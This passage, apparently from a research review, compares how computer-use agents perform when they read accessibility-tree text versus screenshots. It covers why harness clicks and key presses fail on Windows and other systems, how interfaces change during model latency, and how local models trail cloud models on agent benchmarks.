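| Drag and drop | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 29.7% |
| Text and code editors | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 83.6% |
| Sliders, meters, colour pickers | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 74.0% |

The tree's largest gain over coordinates was 21 points, on editors. Editors were still hard because agents found the toolbar but couldn't select text and keep it selected. Menu buttons were easy, but context menus were harder because agents had to keep the menu open long enough to use it after right-clicking.

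The tree made no real difference on slider tasks. An agent can read a slider's current value in the text, but it still has to move the handle to the right place. Drag and drop was the only task family where Browser-Use did badly. Its actions work on the page's elements and can't reproduce a real drag across the screen, so GPT-5.4 scored 55% with Browser-Use, compared with 70% with the tree.

Many of the hardest components for agents are trivial for people. Agents succeeded 24.4% of the time at resizing table columns, 38.3% at moving the divider between two panes, and 39.9% at setting a slider with two handles. People needed fewer than two steps on average for each. Guan and colleagues found nine component types where people needed at most two steps and agents succeeded less than 60% of the time. They found none that were hard for people and easy for agents. The browser's plain drop-down list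 was a surprise among the 15 hardest, with agents succeeding 53.1% of the time.

Clutter hurt the agents that worked by coordinates far more than those that had the tree. On pages with a medium amount of surrounding material, agents working by coordinates scored an average of 14.3 points lower than on clean pages, while agents with the tree scored only 0.2 points lower. Tight spacing lowered scores by 13.6 points for agents working by coordinates and by 4.5 points for those with the tree.

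GPT-5.4 scored higher by coordinates than with the tree on clean pages (86.1% versus 81.6%), but lower on pages with medium clutter (72.6% versus 82.3%). Most pages in the benchmark had little or no clutter, so the model's slightly higher overall score without the tree might not hold on real websites, which tend to have plenty.

### How the runs failed

The researchers used a rule-based program to classify 8,864 failed runs from five models, and GPT-5.4 to classify 2,752 failed runs from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

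| Cause of failure | Rule-based program | GPT-5.4's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration: right control, wrong amount | 20.2% | – |
| Lost transient state: a pop-up, selection or editing mode closed too early | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Missing commit | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Wrong element, or wrong one of several similar elements | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Loop without a more specific cause | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Missing procedure: the agent didn't know how the control works | 9.6% | 24.1% |
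| Failed drag | 4.3% | – |
| Wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The percentages are rough. GPT-5.4 had no separate categories for calibration and drags. The rule-based program first guesses the cause from the type of component, so it counts a failed slider task as a calibration error unless the log shows another cause. Another AI model reviewed 20 of the cases and changed five labels. But both methods found the same main causes, which matter more than their exact order.

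The table is also skewed towards failures of aiming and seeing because, judging by the pass rates, only about a quarter of the 8,864 runs had the tree. An agent that acts by element reference should pick the wrong row less often. It can still fail to press Apply, lose an open menu, or type into a table cell that needs a double-click first.

Of the failed runs, 55.8% ended with the agent repeating the same action. Guan and colleagues call this looping a symptom because it occurred at similar rates, roughly 48% to 67%, whatever the underlying cause.

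Two of their cases show how this happens. In one, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42%. The bar was about 100 pixels wide, so a small error in the drag meant a large error in the value. The agent made smaller and smaller nudges and ran out of steps at about 28%. In the other, the same model had to reorder a column of cards to match a reference panel. It misread the panel and concluded at each of the 20 steps that the cards were already in order, so it never moved one. A harness that detected the repetition could have stopped both runs early, but it would not have enabled the first agent to set the meter or corrected the second agent's misreading.

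### Text alone against images alone

At least four studies from 2025 and 2026 have given the same model text without an image and an image without text.

*TimeWarp* (2026) comes closest to testing a local agent, because it ran small open models on the researchers' own machines. It set 231 goals on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with each site shown in six designs from different periods of the web. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) used 508 tasks from 66 Android apps. It showed the model recorded screens one by one and counted a task as done if the model chose a valid action every time, so no agent could end up on a screen outside the recording.

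In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) asked GPT-4o which elements to use next on 52 recorded web pages. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) contains 91 shopping tasks across four simulated shops, and a later version of the study adds results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The table uses the *WebMall* tasks about finding the cheapest product.

| Study | Model | Text only | Plain screenshot only |
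|---|---|---|---|
| *TimeWarp* | Qwen-3 VL 8B | 23.0% | 0.6% |
| *TimeWarp* | Gemma-3 12B | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Im and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 4.7% |
| Im and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Schiepanski and Piël | GPT-4o | 62% | 2% |
| Peeters and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Peeters and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 54.4% | 3.3% |

Agents scored higher with text in every comparison, but some of these screenshot scores are suspiciously low. In the shopping study, Qwen kept clicking an element that was invisible or no longer there, because it couldn't match the picture to the element numbers its actions required. An agent that acts by coordinates wouldn't need to do this matching. *TimeWarp* uses the same browser framework, and its screenshot score of 0.6% also suggests a bigger problem than misreading images. Gemma's scores of 18.3% with text and 8.8% with screenshots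 are probably a fairer estimate of the difference for a small model.

Numbered marks narrowed the gap, but results with them depended heavily on how a site looked. Across the six designs, Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 2.6% and 21.4% with marks and between 19.4% and 27.5% with the tree. A redesign can move everything on the screen while leaving much of the text unchanged. For someone who wants an agent to keep working after a redesign, steadier scores may matter as much as the average.

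In *TimeWarp*, the best agent reading the tree without extra training was Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a text-only model small enough for an ordinary laptop. It completed 28.8% of the tasks, more than either larger vision model did with any input. People completed 97.1%. Llama-3.1 8B, another text-only model, completed less than 1% before extra training. On this evidence, a small local model should read text, but can still be expected to fail most tasks of this kind.

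The form of the text also matters. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared the accessibility tree with fuller HTML and found that stronger models made better use of the extra detail, while smaller models in the same family tended to be hurt more by it. That favours the compact tree for local agents, but a harness can simplify a page too much. When Schiepanski and Piël removed most of the HTML's nesting but kept many of the attributes that describe each element, GPT-4o chose correctly on 73% of pages. That fell to 46% when they flattened the page completely into lightly formatted text with the controls inserted.

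Adding a screenshot to the text has had mixed results. In the Android study, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 5.9% to 15.9% and, with numbered marks, GPT-4.1's from 28.2% to 32.7%. In the shopping study, it usually lowered scores. GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 52% on searches for a specific product, and Qwen 3.6 Plus fell from 54% to 17% on searches for the cheapest product. GPT-5.4 improved on complete purchases, from 62.5% to 75%, but that gain equals one task in eight.

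Removing text from an agent that uses both text and screenshots can hurt its performance just as much. In *See, Plan, Snap* (2026), which had agents build programs in the children's coding tool Scratch, GPT-5's score fell from 16.67% to 8.33% when it had only screenshots and no list of elements.

### Which side is right, and for which agents

The case for text is strongest for small models and for ordinary controls such as buttons, fields and checkboxes. An agent that reads text doesn't have to work out where on the screen to click. *Whose Agent Are You?* points out that it can also find a button further down the page, which a screenshot-only agent would have to scroll to. This assumes that the button has a name, and the selection effect that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found may make text readers look better in tests than they are. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) notes that producing and reading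 the accessibility tree can make each task much slower, depending on the program.

The case for screenshots is strongest for large, recent models and for programs with poor accessibility trees. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave Gemini Flash models the same operations either through a graphical interface or as direct text commands. Across four sets of tasks, the scores were within four points of each other, and the graphical interface scored higher on two. Direct commands are cleaner than an accessibility tree, so a model this capable might gain little from a tree either. But on a harder set of 912 component tasks from Guan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 34.6% even though it had the best score by coordinates.

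The best input depends on the program. *AJ-Bench* (2026) had two models judge whether office tasks had been done correctly. Screenshots worked best for Word, and combining them with the tree worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as the combination. Vardanyan concludes from the gaps in real websites' trees that browser agents should combine the two, but this isn't possible for users whose local model can't process images.

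Some tasks can't be done from the tree because the necessary information is only in a picture. *VisualWebArena* (2024) has 910 such web tasks, for example buying a green polo shirt when the page's text doesn't include the colour. GPT-4 completed 7.25% of them from the tree. When a smaller model wrote a caption for every image and the harness added the captions to the tree, GPT-4 completed 12.75%. GPT-4V, which also saw the screenshot, completed 15.05%, and 16.37% when the screenshot had numbered marks. Captions recovered most of the difference without the main model seeing any images, although a local user would need memory for the second model.

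## Why do actions fail when the agent has found the right element?

When a model outputs "click e6", it may have chosen the right button, but the harness still has to press it in the program. Microsoft's *You can't simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited* (2025) gives the two usual ways to do this on Windows. The harness can use UI Automation or, if the program doesn't support that well enough, send synthetic input.

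Through UI Automation, the harness calls the element's own action without moving the mouse pointer. With synthetic input, it inserts artificial key presses and clicks into the same stream as input from the real keyboard and mouse. Windows sends the key presses to whatever has keyboard focus and the clicks to whatever is under the pointer, which may not be the element the model chose. The Mac tool agent-desktop, like Cua's driver, tries the element's own action first and falls back to mouse events.

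### When the element's own action goes wrong

Invoke, the UI Automation call that presses a button, sends a request that the program should accept immediately and carry out afterwards. A successful return means only that the program accepted the request, so if the button's code then fails, the harness still reports a successful click.

In some programs, the call that presses a button doesn't return immediately. This depends entirely on how the program implements the call, according to Microsoft's *InvokePattern.Invoke Method*. The worst case is a button that opens a modal dialog, a window the user must answer before the rest of the program will respond. Microsoft's *Invoke Control Pattern* says the calling program can then remain blocked. Suppose the agent presses Delete and an "Are you sure?" dialog opens. The call won't return until someone answers the dialog, so unless the harness made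 the call in a separate thread, it can't press Yes, and the agent hangs until a person does.

An element can also have more than one action. Microsoft gives the example of Excel's Fill Color button, where one operation opens the menu of colours and another, Invoke, fills the selected cells with the chosen colour. If a harness translates every click into Invoke, a model that tries to open the menu will recolour the cells instead.

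A harness can replace a text field's whole content in one operation, without any key presses, but some programs check text or enable a button only in response to key presses. The field may then contain the right text while the Submit button stays disabled, or the program may save the old value. The field looks correct in the snapshot, so the model has little evidence that the field is the cause.

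Microsoft's article on PostMessage describes a related failure, in which a customer tried to control another program by placing fake keyboard messages in its message queue. The program had a hook, a piece of its own code that Windows calls for each real key press. The fake messages bypassed the hook, so the program received text with no matching key presses and went out of sync. Synthetic input would have triggered the hook, which is one reason a harness may need to simulate typing even when it could set the text directly.

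### When keys and clicks go to the wrong place

Typing works only if the right window has the keyboard focus, and the harness can't always give it focus. According to Microsoft's *SetForegroundWindow function (winuser.h)*, Windows doesn't let a program force a window to the front while the user is working in another one, and flashes the window's taskbar button instead. This is a particular problem for a local agent because its user may be working on the same computer. If the user is writing an email and the harness types without checking the focus, its text goes into the email.

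A developer's tests can also miss this fault, because programs running under a debugger are exempt from the rule. Microsoft describes a customer whose program could come to the front only when started under a debugger. Other programs can also take the focus. CodeKing's *My AI Agent Kept Missing Buttons, So I Used Windows UI Automation* lists an agent typing into the wrong field because a notification had taken the focus.

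An action can also fail because the user is already holding down a key. Windows doesn't release held keys before it adds the agent's keystrokes, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. If the user is holding Ctrl when the agent types an "s", many programs will save the file.

An open modal dialog also blocks clicks on the main window. The main window's buttons may still be in the snapshot, with good names and no sign that they are unavailable, but clicking them does nothing until someone closes the dialog. The harness can detect this because Microsoft's *WindowInteractionState Enum* includes one state for a window blocked by a modal window and another for a window that is ready for the user. The "Running" state is less useful because a running window may still not respond.

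When the harness falls back to the mouse, a text-reading agent can choose the right element and still click the wrong place. The harness clicks the middle of the element, using the position given by the snapshot's source, and display scaling can make that position wrong. Microsoft's *UI Automation and Screen Scaling* gives the example of a button that a developer placed at (100, 48). On a screen scaled to 125%, the button's physical position is (125, 60), but a program that ignores scaling may still use (100, 48). Its click then lands 25 pixels too far left and 12 too high, enough to hit a neighbouring icon on a crowded toolbar.

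A harness can avoid most of this by declaring to Windows that it handles scaling itself, but errors can still occur when two monitors use different scaling. In *MS Teams*, a report on Microsoft's support site, a developer opened Teams on a monitor at 100% and moved it to one at 125%. An inspection tool then gave the search box's left edge as 2,935 and its top as 280, while the pointer's physical position was 2,454 and 10. A click at the reported position would have missed by hundreds of pixels. The fault may also be in the target program. Microsoft describes the same symptom with SAP, business software that doesn't fully support scaling. The pointer moves and seems to reach the element, but the click misses.

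Finally, the agent may lack permission. Windows blocks synthetic input from an ordinary program to one with higher privileges, such as an installer running as administrator. The call that sends the input fails, but neither its return value nor the error code identifies the cause. Microsoft's *SendInput doesn't work but it doesn't return an error* describes a different case, in which a customer tried to send input to the Windows login screen. The call reported success but did nothing because the program lacked one access right.

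On a Mac, the user has to grant the Accessibility permission, and agent-desktop lists a missing permission as a cause of failed tests. On Linux, whether an action works can depend on the desktop. A user in *KDE support for Compute Use by AI Agents?* found automation more limited and buggier under the newer display system, Wayland, than under the older one, X11. Deskwright, a Linux tool for agents, includes a health check that reports which mechanisms work on the current desktop.

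Calling the element's own action avoids problems with focus, held keys and coordinates, so it is the better default for an agent that reads the accessibility tree. But it works only if the developer implemented the action properly, which is least likely for custom controls, and these also have the worst names and states.

### The interface changes while the model is thinking

A click on the right element can still fail if the screen changes before the agent acts. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds between observation and action on ten *OSWorld* tasks, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. The agent used screenshots and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a cloud model. A text-reading agent has the same gap, and a local model on a slow computer may take longer.

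Suppose the user wants to delete an advertisement from the inbox. In this invented example, the snapshot contains:

```
- list "Inbox" [ref=e30]:
  - row "Weekly offers" [ref=e31]:
    - button "Delete" [ref=e32]
  - row "Invoice for March" [ref=e33]:
    - button "Delete" [ref=e34]
```

The model correctly chooses e32, but a new message arrives first.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The harness takes the snapshot. |
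| 0.2 s | The model starts to process it. |
| 3.0 s | A message from the user's landlord arrives at the top, and every row moves down by one. |
| 6.4 s | The model outputs a click on e32. |
| 6.5 s | The harness looks up e32 and acts. |

What happens at 6.5 seconds depends on what the harness stored for e32. If it stored coordinates, it deletes the landlord's message.

If the harness stored the system's identifier for the button, the result depends on how the mail program redrew the list. The program may have kept the old button and moved it down, so the click acts on the right message. It may have built a new list, so e32 refers to nothing and the harness returns an error. Or it may have reused the top row and its button for the new message, so the click acts on the landlord's message. Microsoft's *IUIAutomationElement::GetRuntimeId method (uiautomationclient.h)* also warns that identifiers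 "can be reused over time", so an old one can later refer to an unrelated element.

A harness can also store a description of the element and check it before acting. According to its documentation, agent-desktop matches the program, the role, the name and a code computed from the element's position and size. If these no longer match, the tool returns an error and suggests a new snapshot. In the inbox, the button now at the top is also called "Delete" and has the same size and position, so the check would probably pass and the agent would delete the wrong message. The check can also reject the right button because it has moved a few pixels, and the agent then needs another cycle. A version number on each reference, as in Vardanyan's harness, doesn't help in the inbox case because e32 comes from the newest snapshot.

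Looking the element up again by role and name fixes some failures and causes others. *fix*, ctate's note on a code change to one browser tool, reports that the tool could work out an element's name one way for the snapshot and another way when it searched for the element again. When the two names differed, it could click the wrong element without reporting an error. The tool now searches the same accessibility tree from which it built the references. Repeated names remain a problem, and for those the harness would also need to store the surrounding row.

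In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on web pages that changed while the agents were planning. They used nine pages of their own, which changed on a schedule, and five real websites. The seven agents that clicked by coordinates failed in all 14 cases. One of them, Midscene, failed even though it also read the page's structure, because it still clicked on a point. The other three, which acted on elements, handled all five cases in which something moved or a pop-up covered the target. If the element had disappeared, their action typically failed instead of hitting something else.

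But those three agents failed the other nine cases, where the element stayed in place but its meaning changed. In one, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was planning, and the agent still bought the ticket, using a valid reference to the right button. In another, a one-time password expired before the agent could submit it. An agent that requests a new password but takes just as long to submit it can repeat this failure indefinitely. The researchers designed these cases to expose the weakness, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

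A check immediately before the action shortens the time in which the page can change unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues added one to an agent that had failed every case. The check recorded changes to the page during planning and cancelled the action if it found any. The agent then passed all 14 cases, in ten runs each, and the time in which a change could go unnoticed fell from around ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds. Warning the model in its prompt that pages can change made no difference. However, the check also counts a refreshing advertisement as a change, so it can stop the agent unnecessarily.

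### Why waiting doesn't solve it

The harness can also read the screen too early. After a click, a page may take several seconds to load, and a snapshot taken during that time describes a state that will soon change. The simplest precaution is a fixed wait after every action, but no single length suits every program. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, found waits from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for *OSWorld*. If the wait is short, the snapshot can show a half-loaded page. Waiting ten seconds after each of 20 actions adds more than three minutes to a task, and a message such as "Upload failed" may appear and vanish before the harness takes its snapshot.

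Waiting until the interface stops changing is unreliable, because a page can pause while it waits for a server and then change again. Other pages never stop changing, because they have a clock, a video or a stream of advertisements. tianpan.co (2026) reports the same problem with waiting for network traffic to stop, since it never does on many pages that work normally. The post recommends waiting for a specific event, such as a particular element appearing. Someone then has to choose that event for each site, which is a lot of work if the agent is meant to operate any program.

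Su and colleagues measured how often bad timing affects agents on 100 *OSWorld* tasks. With a large cloud model, the agent's action was out of date on 17.4% of steps because the screen had changed, and the agent looked at the screen too early on 9.6%. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that can run on a powerful personal computer, the figures were 17.2% and 11.4%. Both agents saw only screenshots. An agent that acts by element reference should avoid some of the outdated clicks, but it would still sometimes look at the screen too early.

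The researchers then trained a small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to detect when the screen was ready. It could also interrupt the main model or cancel an action. With the cloud model, this cut the share of early looks to 2.6% and of outdated actions to 8.3%, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs. On these mostly static tasks, bad timing seems to slow the agent down more than it makes it fail. A version that only waited for the pixels to stop changing took 771 seconds per task, compared with 612 for the trained model.

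Timing mattered more on 49 web tasks where the page kept changing by itself. With the cloud model, the success rate was 33.3% with a fixed two-second wait, 30.6% with rules based on changing pixels, and 44.2% with the trained watcher. The ordinary agent, which also used a fixed wait, scored 39.5% in separate runs, so the watcher's advantage may be smaller than the first comparison suggests. The watcher also can't help when an interface changes faster than the main model can respond. In a colour-matching game, the coloured squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent needed to produce a click on the cyan one. The watcher cancelled the click, and the next attempt succeeded only because the squares stayed in place long enough.

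### People and agents on the same 60 tasks

The A11y-CUA study, which Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in 2026, compares models with people who operate a computer without seeing it. Its 16 participants, eight sighted and eight blind or with low vision, all attempted the same 60 tasks on Windows, such as making a chart in Excel or adding a song to a playlist. The researchers then gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cloud model from September 2025, and to Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model they ran on two workstation graphics cards.

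| Who did the tasks | Completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99% | 92 s |
| Blind and low-vision participants | 85% | 211 s |
| Claude, mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 s |
| Claude, keyboard only | 41.67% | 651 s |
| Qwen, mouse and keyboard | 20% | 135 s |
| Qwen, keyboard only | 0% | 585 s |

The keyboard-only condition only approximates screen-reader use. A screen reader was running, but the agent received neither its speech nor the accessibility tree, so it had to work out from screenshots where the keyboard focus was. By contrast, a blind user hears each element's name as the focus reaches it, and a text-reading agent can call an element's action without moving the focus to it.

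Qwen's score of zero is even less informative about individual controls, because the model never found the program it needed. It kept pressing Alt+Tab, which switches between open windows, but each run started with all programs closed, so there was often nothing to switch to.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues sort the agents' weaknesses into three gaps. The perception gap is missing information, such as a screen reader's announcement that a box has changed state. The cognitive gap is losing track of the task, especially between programs. Using only the keyboard, Claude completed 75% of the system tasks, which mostly involved one program, but only two of the 12 workflow tasks, which required moving between programs. On many tasks it found the right document but stopped before finishing the task. The action gap is poor use of the available controls, including too few keyboard shortcuts and failed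 drags. It also includes doing everything except pressing Save or Apply, a failure that Guan and colleagues also found in their component tests.

The tree would supply much of the missing information, and direct actions would replace many key presses, but a model could still lose track of its task after switching programs.

The blind participants had many of the same mechanical problems. Switching programs often moved the focus, and they had to find their place again. About 72% of their key presses were Tab or arrow keys, mostly to get to a control. But they checked which window was active before they acted, while the keyboard-only agent often kept sending commands to the wrong program after a dialog appeared. They also waited for the screen reader to finish speaking, and repeated an action to confirm its result before committing it. When one route failed, they tried another, such as opening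 a context menu from the keyboard when they couldn't reach a toolbar button.

These habits made them slower than the sighted participants, but they still took about a third of the time Claude took with the keyboard alone. However, all eight failed to record a selected area of the screen because they didn't know the keyboard shortcuts they needed. The sighted participants selected the area by dragging a box around it.

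## What does running the model locally cost in reliability?

In the A11y-CUA study, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B completed about a quarter as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with mouse and keyboard. Both worked from screenshots, so most of the gap probably comes from the models themselves. The best models don't fit on a personal computer, so a local user has to use a less capable one. A personal computer is also slow to read a long snapshot, which makes the agent more likely to act on a screen that has since changed.

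### How far behind local models are

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) tested cloud and open models on 1,000 automatically generated tasks in 33 desktop programs, including browsers, office tools and Blender. After each run, a program checks the files and settings the agent should have changed. A task has 6.9 of these checks on average and counts as complete only if all of them pass. The agents saw screenshots and no text. The table compares their results with the same models' published scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of *OSWorld*. The number in a model's name is how many billions of weights it has.

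| Model | OSWorld-Verified | New tasks completed | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (cloud) | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (cloud) | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 (cloud) | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% |

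The last four models can run on a personal computer, though the 27B model needs a powerful machine. The 27B model completed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.4, and Qwen-3.5-9B completed about a ninth as many. The smaller models often completed part of a task. Qwen-3.5-9B passed almost a third of the checks, but a partly completed task can leave the user with a half-edited document.

The small models' scores also fell far more between the old test and the new one. GPT-5.4 dropped by 6.7 points, Qwen-3.5-9B by 34 and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B by 46.6. Wei and colleagues conclude that what the open models learned for the older test carries over poorly to other software. GUI-OWL's results support this. The model, built to operate interfaces, came within four points of the general-purpose Qwen-3.5-27B on the old test but completed less than a fifth as many of the new tasks. That would happen if developers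 had tuned small specialised models to the kinds of tasks and programs in OSWorld.

The new tasks may also be harder, since Wei and colleagues discarded short and easy ones. A longer task gives a weak model more chances to fail. A rough check is to assume that a given model is equally likely to fail at every step. GPT-5.4's drop would then mean that the new tasks are about 1.3 times as long as the old ones. At that length, Qwen-3.5-9B should have completed about 31% of them, four times its actual rate, so length alone probably doesn't explain its drop.

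Another possible cause is the harness. Gemini 3 Flash completed only 16.4% of the new tasks, although it did well on the component tests of Guan and colleagues. It had no built-in desktop actions in this set-up, so the researchers prompted it to write its actions in the format of the Qwen models. The unfamiliar format may have lowered its score considerably, and the same could be true of some open models. The harness also made the test easier in one respect. It tried to save the agent's work at the end, so an agent that didn't save could still pass, whereas it would fail on a user's own computer.

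### Small models that read text

Most small models are poorly suited to screenshots, so these scores may understate what a model that reads screen text can do. Two 2026 studies tested small models on text alone.

For *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government portal, with 75 text-based tasks on each. The harness gives the agent two numbered lists from the page's HTML, one of links and one of forms. *Read More, Think More* used real accessibility trees on WorkArena, a set of 330 office tasks, such as ordering equipment and filtering lists, on the business platform ServiceNow. In the second column, every model had the tree and no image.

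| Model | Six test websites, English | WorkArena, tree only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (cloud) | 86.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cloud) | 85.3% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna (cloud) | 83.6% | – |
| GPT-5.1 (cloud) | – | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (cloud) | – | 52.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.2% | 46.4% |
| Gemma3-27B | 52.9% | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.1% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | – | 33.2% |
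| Gemma3-4B | 12.7% | – |

The gap is much narrower here than on the desktop tasks. On WorkArena, gpt-oss-20b finished within ten points of GPT-5.1 when both read the tree. This is the most encouraging result for local agents, but it understates the gap because the tree is not GPT-5.1's best input. With the page's HTML instead, GPT-5.1 rose to 73.3% and gpt-oss-20b fell to 27.6%. When each model gets its better input, the gap is about 27 points. On the six test websites, gpt-oss-20b failed 2.6 times as often as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the lighter cloud models.

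Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of the tasks in one study and none in the other. The tasks differed, and so did the amount of work the harness left to the model. In Monjur and colleagues' harness, a single command fills in all the fields of a form and submits it, so the agent can't fill in a form without submitting it, lose an open menu or run out of steps halfway through. On WorkArena, the agent had to operate the controls one by one, with a limit of 15 steps.

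The score of gpt-oss-20b also depends on how much it reasons. It completed 46.4% of the WorkArena tasks at high reasoning effort, but only 20.0% at low effort. A personal computer can't generate long reasoning as quickly as a cloud service can.

Running the model locally costs more reliability for people who don't work in English. When Monjur and colleagues translated the same sites and tasks into Hindi, the hosted Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 1.5 points, while gpt-oss-20b, which can run locally, lost 10.4. In Amharic, Gemini lost 7.3 points and gpt-oss-20b lost 33.3, which left gpt-oss-20b at about 31%.

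### Does a larger or newer model help?

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones when they are closely related, as with the three Gemma models in the table, but size is a poor guide across different models. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) tested 20 open models on tasks such as finding places where a manuscript broke a journal's rules. In one manuscript with 40 planted violations, the best model, at 81 gigabytes, found 36, while the 17-gigabyte Qwen3.8-27B found 33. The 120B version of gpt-oss found fewer than the 20B version. These tasks tested reading, not computer use, but the results suggest that a user may gain more from a newer model than from a larger, older one.

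Agent work seems to require a minimum model size. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested 4-bit models on tasks involving files and code. A 2B model passed 8 of 75 attempts (10.7%), a 4B model passed 77.3%, and a 9B model, whose file is about 6.5 gigabytes, passed 80.0%. The two larger models could do several steps in a row when the interface was clean. A 9B model scored 80% on files, but Qwen-3.5-9B scored 7.8% on desktop programs, which suggests that much of the difficulty for small models lies in operating the screen.

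Developers keep releasing small models trained for computer use. *cua-speedrun* (2026) lists Fara-1.5, MolmoWeb and Qwen-CUA, and notes that several large general models now have reported scores above the human level on OSWorld-Verified. Given the drops that Wei and colleagues found, a good OSWorld score from a small model's own developer is weak evidence of reliability.

*OSWorld-Science* (September 2026), an independent evaluation, gave Qwen-CUA and 11 other models 146 tasks in scientific software, with screenshots as input. Qwen-CUA was one of five models that produced no usable result in 60% to 78% of their runs. The five also included two cloud models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these tasks are hard for much larger models too.

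### Typical faults of small models

Some runs fail after the model has made the right decision, because the harness can't read its answer. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) tested 40 local models in an agent that queries databases. In most of the failures, the model had acted and obtained correct information, which was then lost in the handover to the server. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that models below some size can't keep a series of tool calls going. The captured calls showed a few recurring mechanical mistakes.

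In the Preferences dialog, for example, the correct command was a click on e4. A small model might output this instead:

```
I'll check the box first.
{"action": "click", "target": "checkbox e4"}
```

A person would know what was meant, but a strict harness looks for an element called "checkbox e4", finds none and rejects the command. Monjur and colleagues then return an error message, so the model can try to correct itself. The harness in *OSWorld-Science* instead treats an unreadable reply as a request to wait, so the model gets another screenshot of the same screen.

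Better local models make fewer mistakes of this kind. In the data-engineering tests, the stronger agents failed less often at the interface and more often at the task itself. Some produced a plausible file and didn't check it properly before submitting it.

A small model may also refer to elements that don't exist. On WorkArena, gpt-oss-20b did this much more often when it had the long HTML than when it had the tree, while GPT-5.1 showed almost no change. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more of these errors with the HTML when its reasoning budget was small, but not when it was large, so more reasoning helps here as well. Invented references do little direct harm because the harness rejects them, but choosing a real element that is wrong is more dangerous because the harness carries out the click.

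An agent can lose the user's goal when its prompt and answer outgrow the context window, because the software that runs the model may drop the oldest text, which is often the instructions and the goal. Ozaki ran into this with a paper of more than 70,000 tokens and a window of 65,536. The software discarded the beginning of the paper while the model was writing, and nine sets of results were useless. In an agent, the same fault would look like the model failing to follow the user's instructions.

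A harness can prevent the overflow by keeping less history, but then the agent may forget what it has tried. *OSWorld-Science* varied the amount of history given to Claude Opus 5, a cloud model, on 23 tasks in a program for examining tissue images. With only the previous screenshot and reply in the prompt, the agent took an average of 52 steps and scored 35.2%, counting partial credit. With the last ten pairs, it took 22 steps and scored 57.0%. The scores come from one run per task, so they could partly be luck. The drop in steps fits the researchers' explanation that the agent with less history repeated actions it could no longer see. Text notes take up less room than screenshots, so a text-reading agent can remember more steps in the same window if the model writes useful notes.

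Repetition is harder to attribute to small model size. *OSWorld-Science* counted a reply as repeated if its actions matched those of one of the previous three replies. Qwen3.7-Plus repeated 25% of its replies and Qwen-CUA 21%, while no other model repeated more than 9%. But Qwen3.7-Plus is a closed cloud model, so the repetition may have more to do with the Qwen family than with size. On the study's six map tasks, both models also kept clicking in the wrong place because they misjudged the screen's coordinates. An agent has a reason to click again if it sees nothing happen, and one that acts by element reference wouldn't misjudge coordinates in this way.

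Small models can also get stuck repeating themselves within a single answer. One 14-gigabyte model in Ozaki's tests wrote the same finding 358 times over 37 minutes and detected 4 of the 40 violations. When the prompt divided the rules into eight areas, the model finished in 156 seconds and detected 19.

Other runs end too soon. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B used about 62,000 tokens per text task, while many cloud models used more than 200,000. The lower figure often came from runs that the model abandoned or that were cut short, so it is not good evidence of efficiency.

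A model with access to a tool may not use it well. Ozaki gave 15 models two online databases to look up four official abbreviations of journal names. Six models got all four right. Three never made a call, and the other six made 2 to 19 calls and still answered wrongly.

### What quantisation costs

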